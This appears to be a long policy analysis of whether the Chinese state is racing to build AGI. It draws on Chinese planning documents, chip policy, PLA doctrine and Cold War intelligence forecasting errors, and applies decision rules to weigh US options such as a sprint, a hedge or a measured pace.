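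The phrase already appears in the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Johnson quotes the phrase from an item in the plan about mathematical models and theory. The item shows that AGI was a research interest by then but doesn't make it a national goal. ChinaTalk's Sceptic points out that the government's priorities in those years were narrower products such as facial recognition, surveillance systems and self-driving cars.

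In April 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能. The Believer argues that everyone was talking about human-level AI at the time, so the leaders must have had it in mind. The Sceptic cites an article published a couple of months later in the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*. Party media often explain what a major decision meant, and this article contrasted specialised AI with general-purpose AI that could do several tasks, which it said was in its early stages. The Sceptic has the stronger argument, since the article refers directly to the Politburo meeting.

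The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about adoption. The State Council wants the penetration of intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Johnson claims that the plan "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", but none of the passages he quotes from the plan contains the disputed phrase, and China could meet both targets with models well short of human ability.

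The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, is harder to dismiss. It has a clause on exploring paths to 通用人工智能, and translators disagree over whether this means AGI or general-purpose AI. Beijing's city government used almost the same words in 2023, when it called for exploring new paths to 通用人工智能 through robots and systems modelled on the brain. High Capacity, the newsletter of the China scholar Kyle Chan, argues that the city's document uses the term almost interchangeably with plain AI. That may be true of most of the document, but it is a strained reading of the clause on new paths, because China already has general-purpose chatbots and does not need to explore paths to them. "AGI" is therefore probably the better translation in the Five-Year Plan too.

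Even so, "exploring" commits the government to very little. The same plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, particularly in semiconductors. Officials reading both passages would easily see that the second is more urgent.

### Money, chips and companies

A government that wanted to reach AGI first would probably spend heavily on a few very large projects. According to ChinaTalk's Sceptic, the AI "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan cost only about $300 million and funded dozens of small research projects. After the Politburo's statement in 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology listed 通用人工智能 as a focus of a new funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects aimed to set up data centres with just 1,024 AI chips each by 2025. At the speed assumed in the earlier calculation,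 training on that many chips would take more than five months for Kimi K2.5 and nearly 39 years for Grok 4.

A larger sum followed in January 2025, when the Bank of China announced one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years. That is about $28 billion a year, and it covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as chips and data centres. A state bank also tends to prefer safe borrowers to speculative research. The Sceptic compares the programme with Stargate, a private American data-centre project with planned spending of $100 billion a year.

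That comparison shows that China has less money behind AGI, but it is weaker evidence of what the Chinese state wants. Most of the American money comes from private companies, and Microsoft's budget, for example, doesn't show what the US government intends. It is more useful to compare the Chinese state's support for AGI with its support for self-sufficiency in chips, which it clearly treats as urgent. It put $47 billion into the third round of its semiconductor fund, and Chan (2026), in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, called the drive for self-sufficiency "Manhattan Project-like". The government can evidently concentrate resources, but it has not yet done so for AGI, at least in public, although better chips would help if it did.

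The Believer reasonably argues that China would build the missing data centres if American export controls didn't deprive it of chips. The Sceptic replies that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024 alone, but scattered them among small data centres, many of them underused. Neither argument separates what China wants from what it can manage. A later decision by Beijing separates the two more clearly. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that when Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, an advanced chip from the American company Nvidia, Beijing limited imports to favour its own chipmakers.

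A government that expected a short race to AGI would be unlikely to turn away chips that its leading developers needed. The import limits are the closest thing to a costly signal in the Chinese record on AGI, though Beijing probably didn't mean them as a signal. They are also consistent with a longer race, because a government that expected the contest to last 15 years, and feared that Washington might cut off its chips again, would accept a loss now to build up its own industry.

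Regulation has slowed Chinese companies too. Baidu, the search company, had a demonstration version of its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, but it waited months for the government to finish its rules and grant a licence before opening the chatbot to the public. The delay was a sunk cost in CSET's terms, and it shows that Beijing will accept slower releases for political control. But the rules apply to services offered to the public, so a company could keep training stronger models while it waited, and the PLA doesn't need a licence.

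The government's treatment of AI companies is more ambiguous. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his company's goal is AGI, and he met Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, within weeks of the company's success in early 2025. At the meeting with Xi, however, the most prestigious seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD. Official favour can also be temporary. Li Qiang's predecessor praised Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, but regulators later acted against the company.

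### Whether China is racing to AGI

Chan told the House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy. He pointed out that national programmes promote AI in manufacturing, health care and government services, and said that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. His argument is weakest where he attributes much of this to shortages of chips and capital, because a government that badly wanted AGI but lacked the resources might behave in the same way. Beijing's limits on H200 imports strengthen his case, because Beijing chose to impose them.

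William Hannas and his co-authors at CSET believe that the national government shares the goal of AGI. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* refers to a Chinese "push toward AGI" and recommends that the United States monitor it more closely. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes how Wuhan exposes AI to real-world problems in services and industry, and treats this as a step towards general AI. On this view, the robots and city services that Chan regards as an alternative to AGI could lead to it. According to American Affairs, some Chinese researchers who advocate embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world, tend to doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and expect robots and self-driving cars to do so instead.

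This is a serious objection to Chan, because it explains much of his evidence. It also makes the claim about AGI very hard to disprove. If a delivery robot and a hospital chatbot both count as steps towards AGI, almost any AI policy would be evidence of an ambition to build it. American Affairs suggests that the most influential view in Chinese policy is still that AI resembles electricity, a technology whose value comes from widespread use.

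Johnson has a similar difficulty, since he argues that frontier research and adoption are inseparable parts of one strategy. His best evidence is two government initiatives. The city of Beijing, with support from national ministries, set up an institute for general AI in 2020 to build agents with human-like cognitive abilities, and Shanghai announced an AGI programme in April 2025 with separate branches for robots, science and brain-inspired systems. Funding these would be odd if the state had no interest in AGI. But his examples also include a contest for AI applications in Inner Mongolia, and together they don't support his claim that AGI is a top-priority project of the party.

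ChinaTalk judged that its Sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, but warned that this could change if the state began to centralise resources. Since then the evidence has moved somewhat towards the Believer. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes considered four interpretations of what is happening in China and concluded that the country's approach is a messy, still-developing mixture of all four. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley and may never do so.

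An essay in The Wire China argued that the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to resist regulation at home. The companies do have an interest in making the threat look large, which is a reason to check their claims carefully but doesn't show that the claims are false.

Stokes's conclusion fits the evidence best. The Chinese state probably wants AGI, in that it funds research on it and would be glad to have it, but it is probably not racing to get there first. Confidence that it is not racing can only be moderate, because that judgement depends partly on the lack of evidence of a large secret project. The judgement also applies only to the state. Several Chinese companies are openly trying to build AGI, and if one came close, the government could change its mind within weeks.

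### What the PLA wants from AI

Chan also told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and attack. This is consistent with his view of AGI.

The PLA has been much more explicit about AI than the civilian government has been about AGI. Chinese military writers describe modern warfare as passing through three stages: mechanised warfare, built around engines and armour; "informatized" warfare, built around sensors and networks; and "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps forces find targets, make decisions and coordinate unmanned weapons. The Chinese government said in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Xi told the party congress in 2022 that China would develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in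 Emerging Technologies* (2024) also discusses AI for decision-making and for "cognitive warfare", which means influencing what an enemy perceives and decides.

Doctrine is only moderately hard to fake. Officers train on it, but a government can also publish an impressive theory to frighten its enemies. The PLA's tenders for AI are better evidence because the PLA writes them for suppliers who have to deliver something, though they are stronger evidence that the PLA is experimenting with AI than that it is ready to rely on it.

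None of this requires AGI. A program that can only find ships in satellite images, or only keep drones flying together when an enemy jams their radios, can still be useful in a war. Beijing's restraint in buying H200 chips is not reassuring here, because the PLA needs comparatively few of them.

Taiwan is the main reason to think the PLA is preparing to fight American forces in particular. China's government says it prefers peaceful unification but refuses to rule out force. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification are exhausted. In CSET's terms, the law ties the leaders' hands, since they would look weak at home if Taiwan declared independence and they did nothing, which makes the threat to fight in that case fairly credible. Because the United States is the outside power most likely to defend Taiwan, Chinese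 officers planning for a war over the island have to plan for American ships and aircraft.

It is much less clear whether Chinese leaders intend to start such a war without a declaration of independence. Armies prepare even for wars that their governments hope to avoid, as American officers are doing for this one. Yarhi-Milo distinguishes *expansionist* states, which are determined to extend their power, from *opportunistic* states, which want change but will not pursue it when they expect to lose a lot by doing so, and *status quo* states, which want only to keep their position. China openly wants to change Taiwan's status, so it is not a status quo state on this issue, but the evidence fits either of the other two categories.

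If China is opportunistic over Taiwan, its intentions partly depend on its capabilities. Chinese leaders who expect to lose too many ships will wait. If they came to believe that AI would let the PLA blind American forces in the first days of a war, they might attack, even though their aims had not changed. Their decision would depend on how good they believed the PLA's AI to be, and they could be wrong.

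## Checking worst-case estimates against the record

American analysts can misjudge the PLA too, and it may take years to find out whether they have misjudged its AI. US intelligence agencies made similar forecasts about Soviet forces throughout the Cold War, and the government has since declassified many of them. Garthoff compared these forecasts with the forces the Soviet Union built. He concluded that the agencies generally overstated the Soviet threat, but he also found several large underestimates.

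The table compares some of the main forecasts with the outcomes. Heavy bombers and *intercontinental ballistic missiles* (ICBMs) could reach the United States from Soviet territory, while medium bombers and medium-range missiles threatened targets in Europe and Asia. The row on biological weapons is based on Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), and the other rows are based on Garthoff's history.

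| Soviet forces | What American analysts expected | What the Soviet Union had | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700 to 800 (forecasts of 1955–57) | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers | Too high |
| Refuelling tankers | 850 by 1959 (1954) | About 70 | Too high |
| ICBMs | Up to 500 by mid-1961 (1957) | 4 | Too high |
| Medium bombers | About 700 by 1958 (1954–57) | More than 1,400 by 1960 | Too low |
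| Medium-range missile launchers | 250 from mid-1961 onwards (1960) | 709 by mid-1964 | Too low |
| ICBM launchers | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 (1964) | 1,371 | Too low |
| Backfire bombers | 500 by 1984 (Team B, 1976) | 235 | Too high |
| Biological weapons | Some ability to retaliate in kind (1969) | 40 to 50 facilities with about 65,000 staff, at a later date | Too low |

Halving every forecast to correct for exaggeration would have made the figure for heavy bombers more accurate and the figure for medium bombers less accurate.

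### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s American intelligence officers knew little about Soviet aircraft production. Air Force analysts therefore relied on assumptions about how many heavy bombers the Soviet Union would require, and the other agencies, including the CIA, accepted their figures. The forecasts caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap". CIA analysts then studied the aircraft factories in detail, using photographs from U-2 spy planes and other technical intelligence, and by 1958 the gap had disappeared. The forecast of 850 tankers was even weaker, because the Soviet air force had no experience of refuelling in flight at the time.

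US intelligence agencies made a nearly correct forecast before the "missile gap." Until March 1957, they expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM that August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In what Garthoff calls a somewhat panicked reaction, the agencies moved the date up to 1958 or 1959 and forecast up to 500 missiles by mid-1961. The launches proved that Soviet engineers could build an ICBM but were poor evidence of how many the government would order.

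The agencies drew opposite conclusions when the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence concluded that the missile worked and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected technical problems. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that Soviet leaders had put only a handful of the bulky missiles into service and were waiting for a better design.

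During the missile gap debate, Army and Navy intelligence came closest to the actual number of Soviet ICBMs. The CIA's estimates were well above theirs, and the Air Force's were the highest. In June 1961 the Air Force still forecast up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971. The Air Force flew America's bombers and wanted more missiles, so it stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet forces. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so their low estimates may also have reflected self-interest.

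Garthoff blames the missile gap mainly on a lack of information and on the belief that a worst-case estimate was the prudent one. The same caution may explain why the agencies were slow to believe the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, when he truthfully said in January 1960 that his armed forces had 3,624,000 men. The American estimate at the time was 4,325,000. The CIA pressed the US military services to justify their figures, and in many cases they could not. A new estimate in May 1960 accepted Khrushchev's number as substantially correct.

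### Mirror-imaging and the estimates that were too low

*Mirror-imaging* means assuming that a rival sees the world as you do. American officers thought mostly about weapons that could cross an ocean, so they expected Soviet officers to do the same. But Soviet leaders also worried about the American and NATO nuclear forces close to their borders, and they spent heavily on weapons to strike those forces. In 1963 the estimators admitted "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for this spending. They had regarded Europe as a peripheral theatre, which it was not for the Soviet Union.

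The forecasts for medium-range launchers rose from 250 in 1960 to between 350 and 450 in September 1961, and to between 550 and 650 in July 1962. The agencies got the final total right only in March 1963, when little was left to forecast because the Soviet Union had finished about 600 launchers and was building another 75.

Mirror-imaging can make an estimate too high or too low. It led to forecasts for medium-range weapons that were too low, and it made the forecast for tankers too high because American planners, who relied on tankers, assumed that Soviet planners would want them too.

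The agencies made the opposite mistake over ICBMs in the 1960s. They could now count existing missiles accurately, but their long-range forecasts were too low every year from 1963 to 1968. They assumed the Soviet Union wanted ICBMs only to deter an attack, and that several hundred would be enough. In 1964 they all agreed that it would not try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted to deter an attack and had decided to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. The analysts would have done better here if they had assumed Soviet leaders thought more like American ones.

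The Air Force, which had badly exaggerated the missile gap, was less wrong this time. Its highest estimate for 1970, 900 Soviet ICBMs, was still far too low, but in 1966 it correctly argued that the Soviet Union wanted at least as many ICBMs as the United States. An agency's past exaggerations are therefore a poor reason to ignore its next warning.

Another underestimate came in 1962, when the agencies unanimously judged that Soviet leaders probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba. CIA director John McCone disagreed with his analysts, and a U-2 soon photographed the missile sites.

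### The biological weapons programme

In 1969 the CIA judged that Soviet officers were sceptical of biological weapons and that political considerations would weigh heavily against using them first. President Nixon drew on this analysis when he renounced American biological weapons that November. Two years later Soviet leaders secretly ordered a new programme to exploit modern biotechnology. In 1972 they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no routine inspections, so signing it was weak evidence that they intended to comply.

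Smithson calls the CIA's judgement far off the mark. That is a little harsh on the 1969 analysts, since much of her evidence about Soviet war plans dates from the 1980s and the new programme had not yet begun when they made their judgement. The United States failed more seriously later, when it did not grasp how large the programme had grown. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, American intelligence on the subject in the 1970s was meagre and often of dubious value.

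American agencies noticed parts of the programme. In 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency collected four Soviet sources' accounts of an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, where spores had leaked from a military site the year before. A memorandum released by the CIA also raised the possibility that Soviet scientists had tested prototype agents as early as 1981. But no senior scientist defected until 1989, and it was hard to tell from outside what the buildings were for, because laboratories and fermenters for weapons look much like those for medicines and many of the Soviet plants made both.

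The most alarming accounts of the programme were sometimes wrong too. Smithson describes a 1988 decision to assign smallpox and plague to the SS-18, an ICBM with several warheads, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviet Union never completed or tested a system for delivering germs with that missile. The CIA and the Pentagon also thought that Ken Alibek, a senior defector, had exaggerated how much the plants made, though visitors later found that the plants had enormous capacity.

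Iraq is an example of the opposite error. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had tried hard to hide. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq still had biological weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

### Team B

The Soviet Union built more missiles than the low forecasts of the 1960s had predicted, which caused alarm. By the mid-1970s several hard-line members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the official estimates understated the Soviet threat. They proposed that a group of sceptics see the same secret evidence and write a competing estimate. William Colby, then director of the CIA, rejected the idea, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it in 1976. The historian Richard Pipes led the group, which became known as Team B.

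Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing for a third world war as if it were unavoidable. It argued that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. It also dismissed the idea that the Soviet economy might limit the arms build-up.

Garthoff finds that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. Team B forecast more than twice as many Backfire bombers as the Soviet Union built, and a mobile anti-missile system that never appeared. It also overestimated the accuracy of two Soviet ICBMs. When Team B reported, Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending, and they did not speed it up again for nine years. Ten years after the report, Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

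Some of the errors came from how Team B treated missing evidence. Intelligence officers had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and Team B considered this ominous. If both finding a weapon and failing to find it count as evidence of a threat, the search can never lower the estimate. An analyst who takes every gap in the evidence on Chinese AI as a sign of a secret project would have the same problem.

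Stephen Rosen, a Harvard political scientist, defended the exercise in a discussion of Garthoff's history. He agreed that Team B reached some wrong conclusions, but thought it forced analysts to face views they disliked, including the possibility that Soviet leaders valued nuclear superiority more than Americans did. Richard Betts of Columbia University regretted that the exercise ended without a full confrontation between the two sides. Like Team B, the official estimators overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. They did so after successful Soviet tests in 1977 and 1978, and did not discover the error until 1983.

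Rosen's argument supports competing estimates, but not pitting the official view against a single, more frightening one. Garthoff suggests a more imaginative "Team C" would have been more useful. For Chinese AI, the Pentagon could ask one group to argue that the official estimate is too low and another that it is too high.

### Counting forces and forecasting them

Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, judged capability estimates much more favorably in *The Prediction of Soviet Intentions*, an article he wrote as an analyst in the early 1970s. He called the estimates of Soviet military and economic capabilities remarkably accurate and the record on intentions poor. In one of his examples, some analysts expected the Soviet Union to attack across its border with China in 1969 because it had the forces to do so, but the attack never came.

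The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Garthoff found that from the early 1960s, the agencies were generally accurate about the forces the Soviet Union already had. Most of the overestimates concerned future forces. An agency could therefore count the Soviet Union's current missiles correctly and still be badly wrong about how many it would have in five years.

In 1982 CIA analysts discovered one reason why the forecasts kept running high. The estimators forecast each weapon programme separately, and each forecast could look reasonable, but together the programmes would have required a huge and unlikely rise in spending. Suppose a government has 30 billion roubles a year to spend on five weapon programmes that would each cost 10 billion. A forecast that includes all five must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which two the government will drop. The CIA analysts could not tell which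 programmes the Soviet government would drop, and the official estimates stayed too high. Every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces.

The agencies were also slow to notice that Soviet aims had changed. In early December 1988 they advised waiting to see whether Gorbachev would change the Soviet approach to war. Less than a week later he announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe. Some CIA analysts had written in June that there was a good chance of such cuts, but the joint estimates did not include their view.

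### Chinese warheads and the charge of threat inflation

The Pentagon's forecasts of Chinese nuclear warheads have so far been too low. In its 2020 report on the PLA, the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double over the next decade. A year later, it raised the forecast to at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. In its December 2025 report, covered by Noury in Military Times, the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s at the end of 2024. If both counts are right, China roughly tripled its stockpile in about four years.

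In its 2025 report, the Pentagon also noted that production had slowed, but it still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. That would require adding between 65 and 80 a year, so the forecast doesn't depend on a return to the 2020 to 2024 pace of about 100 a year. The Pentagon may still have forecast too few warheads in 2020 and too many in 2021. China does not publish the size of its stockpile, so the later count is also an American estimate, which makes this comparison weaker than the ones Garthoff could make.

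Michael Swaine, a specialist on the Chinese military, makes the broader case against American estimates in *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military*, published by the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained US foreign policy. He argues that many assessments of China use poor or distorted evidence, mistranslate Chinese terms and treat the most alarming reading as the only one. He faults outside commentators for this more than government analysts, but warns that leaders can exaggerate a threat even when their own agencies have described it fairly accurately. He thinks inflating the threat wastes money, weakens moderates in China and makes an avoidable war more likely.

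Swaine accepts that China challenges American interests, and he admits that research on how people exaggerate threats cannot prove that they have exaggerated this one. Critics could obviously cite the warhead figures against him, since a reader who had dismissed the 2020 forecast as alarmist would have been wrong within a few years. But accurate warhead numbers would not refute his objection to claims that China is bent on global domination, which are about intentions.

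Another reply, from political scientists who share Mearsheimer's view of great powers, is that a growing China is dangerous even if its leaders are not especially hostile. Swaine answers that states do judge each other's intentions, and points out that the major industrial democracies have not armed against one another since 1945. That is good evidence that intentions matter, but it is less helpful for judging China, which is not a democracy and has an open dispute with Washington over Taiwan.

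The best way to test Swaine's charge is to check one estimate at a time. The Pentagon also forecast in 2025 that China would have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, up from three, and this forecast will be easy to check. American agencies overestimated the Soviet carrier force in the 1950s, but China is already building and operating carriers.

### The DeepSeek surprise

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that many policymakers and business commentators called a "Sputnik moment". American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* judged that they overstated the technical advance, but that their shock showed how complacent many Americans had been. Some had assumed that Chinese developers could not make breakthroughs without the best chips, and others that Chinese companies could only copy.

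The comparison with Sputnik is more useful as a warning against overreacting to a surprise. Sputnik was a real achievement, but it led the American agencies to replace a good missile forecast with a very bad one. Although it was wrong to decide in late 2024 that China could not compete in AI, it was also a mistake to conclude a few weeks later that it had caught up. Testers in 2026 still found the best Chinese models several months behind the American ones.

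American Affairs also warns that Americans judge the contest by their own preferred measures, such as frontier benchmarks, data centre size and the date of AGI, while Chinese officials put more emphasis on cheap models and practical uses. This mirror-imaging could repeat the errors of the 1950s. Analysts might expect a vast Chinese AGI project because an American planner would want one, as they once expected 800 heavy bombers. They might also pay too little attention to cheap drones and factory robots, as they did to medium bombers.

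### What carries over to AI

Planners can trust an estimate of what Chinese AI does today more than a forecast for 2032. The Cold War agencies usually limited their joint estimates to about five years ahead, and even that was often too far. AI changes faster than missile forces did, so a five-year forecast of AI deserves less confidence.

Analysts can check their totals against the supply of chips, a check that the Soviet forecasts lacked. An analyst might think it likely that the PLA will run thousands of AI agents, that Chinese companies will serve a billion users, and that the state will train a secret frontier model. All three would need chips, and a forecast that counts the same chips three times would repeat the error the CIA found in 1982.

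Planners can't derive a standard correction for worst-case estimates from the record. The cases are few, and they are less independent than the table suggests, because the low ICBM forecasts of the 1960s relied on much the same assumption each year. Selection is also a problem. People remember the missile gap because it was wrong and became a political issue, while accurate forecasts attract little attention. Garthoff, in a history published by the CIA, judges the agency's record to be probably the best. Rosen thought a new generation of scholars should examine the legacy, because most of the experts debating it had taken part. Garthoff also notes that the estimators rarely allowed for Soviet reactions to American plans.

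The biggest difference is that most of the cases involve things analysts could eventually count in photographs. A missile launcher takes months to build and stays where it is, but the PLA's use of an AI model is much harder to see. Military AI is closer to the biological weapons programme, which American agencies underestimated for years, and to Iraq in 2002, where they reported weapons that did not exist. Because the errors in those two cases were opposite, they can't show whether the agencies are more likely to overestimate or underestimate China.

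Analysts could respond by giving a very wide range, but a forecast that wide can also be unhelpful. In 1970 the agencies forecast between 1,350 and 2,100 Soviet ICBMs. The actual number, 1,601, fell inside the range, but Garthoff still thought the range too broad to be of much use.

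## Choosing which case to plan for

According to Garthoff, Cold War estimators leaned towards the worst case because they thought the country could lose a war if they underestimated the threat, but would only buy more defense than it needed if they overestimated it. The same argument is still the main reason for planning against the worst case.

Choosing which case to plan for is like deciding whether to buy insurance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a defence against drone swarms costs $2 billion and would prevent $40 billion of damage if China attacked. On average, the defence pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above 2 ÷ 40, or 5 per cent. A planner who thinks an attack is very unlikely can therefore still be right to buy the defence.

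The same calculation also limits the spending. If the chance of an attack is 1 per cent, the Navy should pay no more than $400 million. Under what became known as the "one percent doctrine", some American officials treated a threat with a 1 per cent chance of being real as a certainty, which would justify paying the full $40 billion. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) blames the doctrine for the excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons, which led the United States to invade as a precaution.

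### Three decision rules

A planner who wants to do this calculation for China needs a probability, and may not have one. Decision theory has rules for choosing with or without probabilities, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) sets out three of them. To use any of the three, the planner lists the possible actions *a* and states of the world *s*, and judges the loss *L*(*a*, *s*) that each action would bring in each state. The planner can then discard any action that never does better than some other action and sometimes does worse, and use one of the rules to choose among the rest.

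Under the *worst-loss rule*, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, the planner finds the largest loss each action could bring and chooses the action whose largest loss is smallest. In symbols, the planner chooses the action *a* that minimises maxₛ *L*(*a*, *s*).

In a 1951 review of Wald's book, Leonard Savage thought that looking only at the worst states was too pessimistic. He proposed comparing each action with the best one available in the same state. The difference between their losses is the action's *regret* in that state. Under the *regret rule*, the planner chooses the action whose greatest regret across all states is smallest.

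The *expected-loss rule* requires a probability for each state. For each action, the planner multiplies the loss in each state by that state's probability and adds up the results, then chooses the action with the lowest total.

Dominitz and Manski stress that decision theory does not show any of these rules to be the best. Manski has argued for the regret rule in statistical work, but a planner can prefer another rule without making a logical error.

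### The rules applied to China

Suppose Washington has three options. In a *sprint*, it puts all the money and electricity it can into reaching AGI first and shortens testing to get AI into its forces sooner. In a *hedge*, it keeps developing AI with normal testing, protects its networks and laboratories, and prepares to speed up if it has to. At a *measured pace*, it develops and buys AI without those preparations. The illustrative losses below combine the cost of each policy with the harm the United States would suffer from falling behind.

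| | Loss if China is racing | Loss if China is not racing | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 40 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| Hedge | 55 | 10 | 55 | 15 |
| Measured pace | 100 | 5 | 100 | 60 |

The worst-loss rule favours the sprint, because 40 is smaller than 55 or 100.

The planner calculates the regrets one column at a time. If China is racing, the sprint is best, so the hedge has a regret of 55 − 40 = 15 and the measured pace has a regret of 100 − 40 = 60. If China is not racing, the measured pace is best, so the sprint has a regret of 30 − 5 = 25 and the hedge has a regret of 10 − 5 = 5. Under the regret rule, the planner chooses the hedge because its greatest regret, 15, is the lowest of the three.

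For the expected-loss rule, let *p* be the probability that China is racing. The expected losses are:

- Sprint: 40*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 + 10*p*
- Hedge: 55*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 45*p*
- Measured pace: 100*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 95*p*

The measured pace and the hedge are equally good when 5 + 95*p* = 10 + 45*p*, which gives *p* = 0.10. The hedge and the sprint are equally good when 10 + 45*p* = 30 + 10*p*, which gives *p* = 20 ÷ 35, or about 0.57. The measured pace is best when *p* is below 0.10, the hedge when it is between 0.10 and about 0.57, and the sprint when it is higher.

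Changing one loss at a time reveals which numbers drive the result.

| Change to the losses | Hedge beats measured pace above | Sprint beats hedge above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Measured pace loses 200 if China is racing | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Measured pace loses 60 if China is racing | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Sprint loses 50 if China is racing | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Sprint loses 15 if China is not racing | 0.10 | 0.25 |

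Advocates of a sprint usually talk about how terrible it would be to fall behind after going slowly. That loss, 100 points in this example, matters a great deal for rejecting the measured pace, but it has no effect on the choice between a sprint and a hedge. That choice depends on how their losses compare. The sprint loses 15 fewer points than the hedge if China is racing and 20 more if China is not. If the sprint's loss in a race rose above 55, it would be worse than the hedge in both columns, and the planner could reject it without using any decision rule.

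Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) include a similar table in *Against racing to AGI* and warn readers not to put much weight on its specific numbers beyond their order. That gives the worst-loss rule an advantage, because a planner can apply it knowing only how the outcomes rank, while the other two rules require the planner to say how much worse one outcome is than another.

Another weakness of the regret rule is that adding an option can change how it ranks the others. Suppose someone proposes a fourth option, an emergency national project that would lose only 20 if China is racing but 60 if it is not. The smallest possible loss in a race is now 20, so the hedge's regret in that case rises to 35, while the sprint's greatest regret stays at 25. The rule now ranks the sprint above the hedge, although the losses from each are unchanged. The emergency project itself ranks below both, with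 a regret of 55. An official who wanted a sprint could therefore get it chosen by proposing a more extreme option.

The table also treats China's choice as fixed, although an American sprint might lead Beijing to start racing.

### When the insurance is expensive or dangerous

The argument from unequal costs is strongest when the precaution is cheap and harmless. Repairing weak networks, for example, helps against Chinese hackers, criminals and badly behaved AI. In *Planning and Preparedness*, RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI looks for "no regret" investments of this kind, which would benefit society whether or not a new risk appears. They are rarely free, but a planner hardly needs to estimate *p* before making them.

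A sprint differs from other preparations because haste can itself cause harm. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on how much. Miles Brundage's chapter describes companies testing new models with outsiders for a few days or weeks, when two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He grants that better testing methods explain part of the change. But he expects competition to weaken testing further, because the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said that the company might relax its safeguards if competitors did.

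Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a slow race could be more dangerous than a fast one. As long as nobody can tell how close a rival is to AGI, governments assume the worst about each other and may miscalculate. She thinks reaching AGI sooner would shorten this period, and that AGI could then help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate. Her argument assumes that governments can observe one another's progress, for example through published tests and the size of computing facilities. If Washington began a sprint because it feared a secret Chinese project, it would probably keep its own work secret too, and Beijing could observe little of its progress.

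The nuclear arms race shows how preparing for one danger can increase another. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, though one was very unlikely. Planning for surprise encouraged the superpowers to keep weapons ready to launch at very short notice and to organise their decisions around speed, which both raised the chance of an accidental launch. Similarly, an AI system that fires without waiting for an officer could be a sensible response to a surprise drone attack but dangerous to leave running the rest of the time.

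Planners may also lack the money and attention to prepare for every worst case. Jim Mitre, in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), compares two popular proposals. A crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project makes sense if the only worry is that China will get AGI first, but it might start a race to build AGI. A moratorium addresses the danger of AI escaping control, but China might use the time to get ahead. Mitre advises leaders not to "over-optimize" for any single problem.

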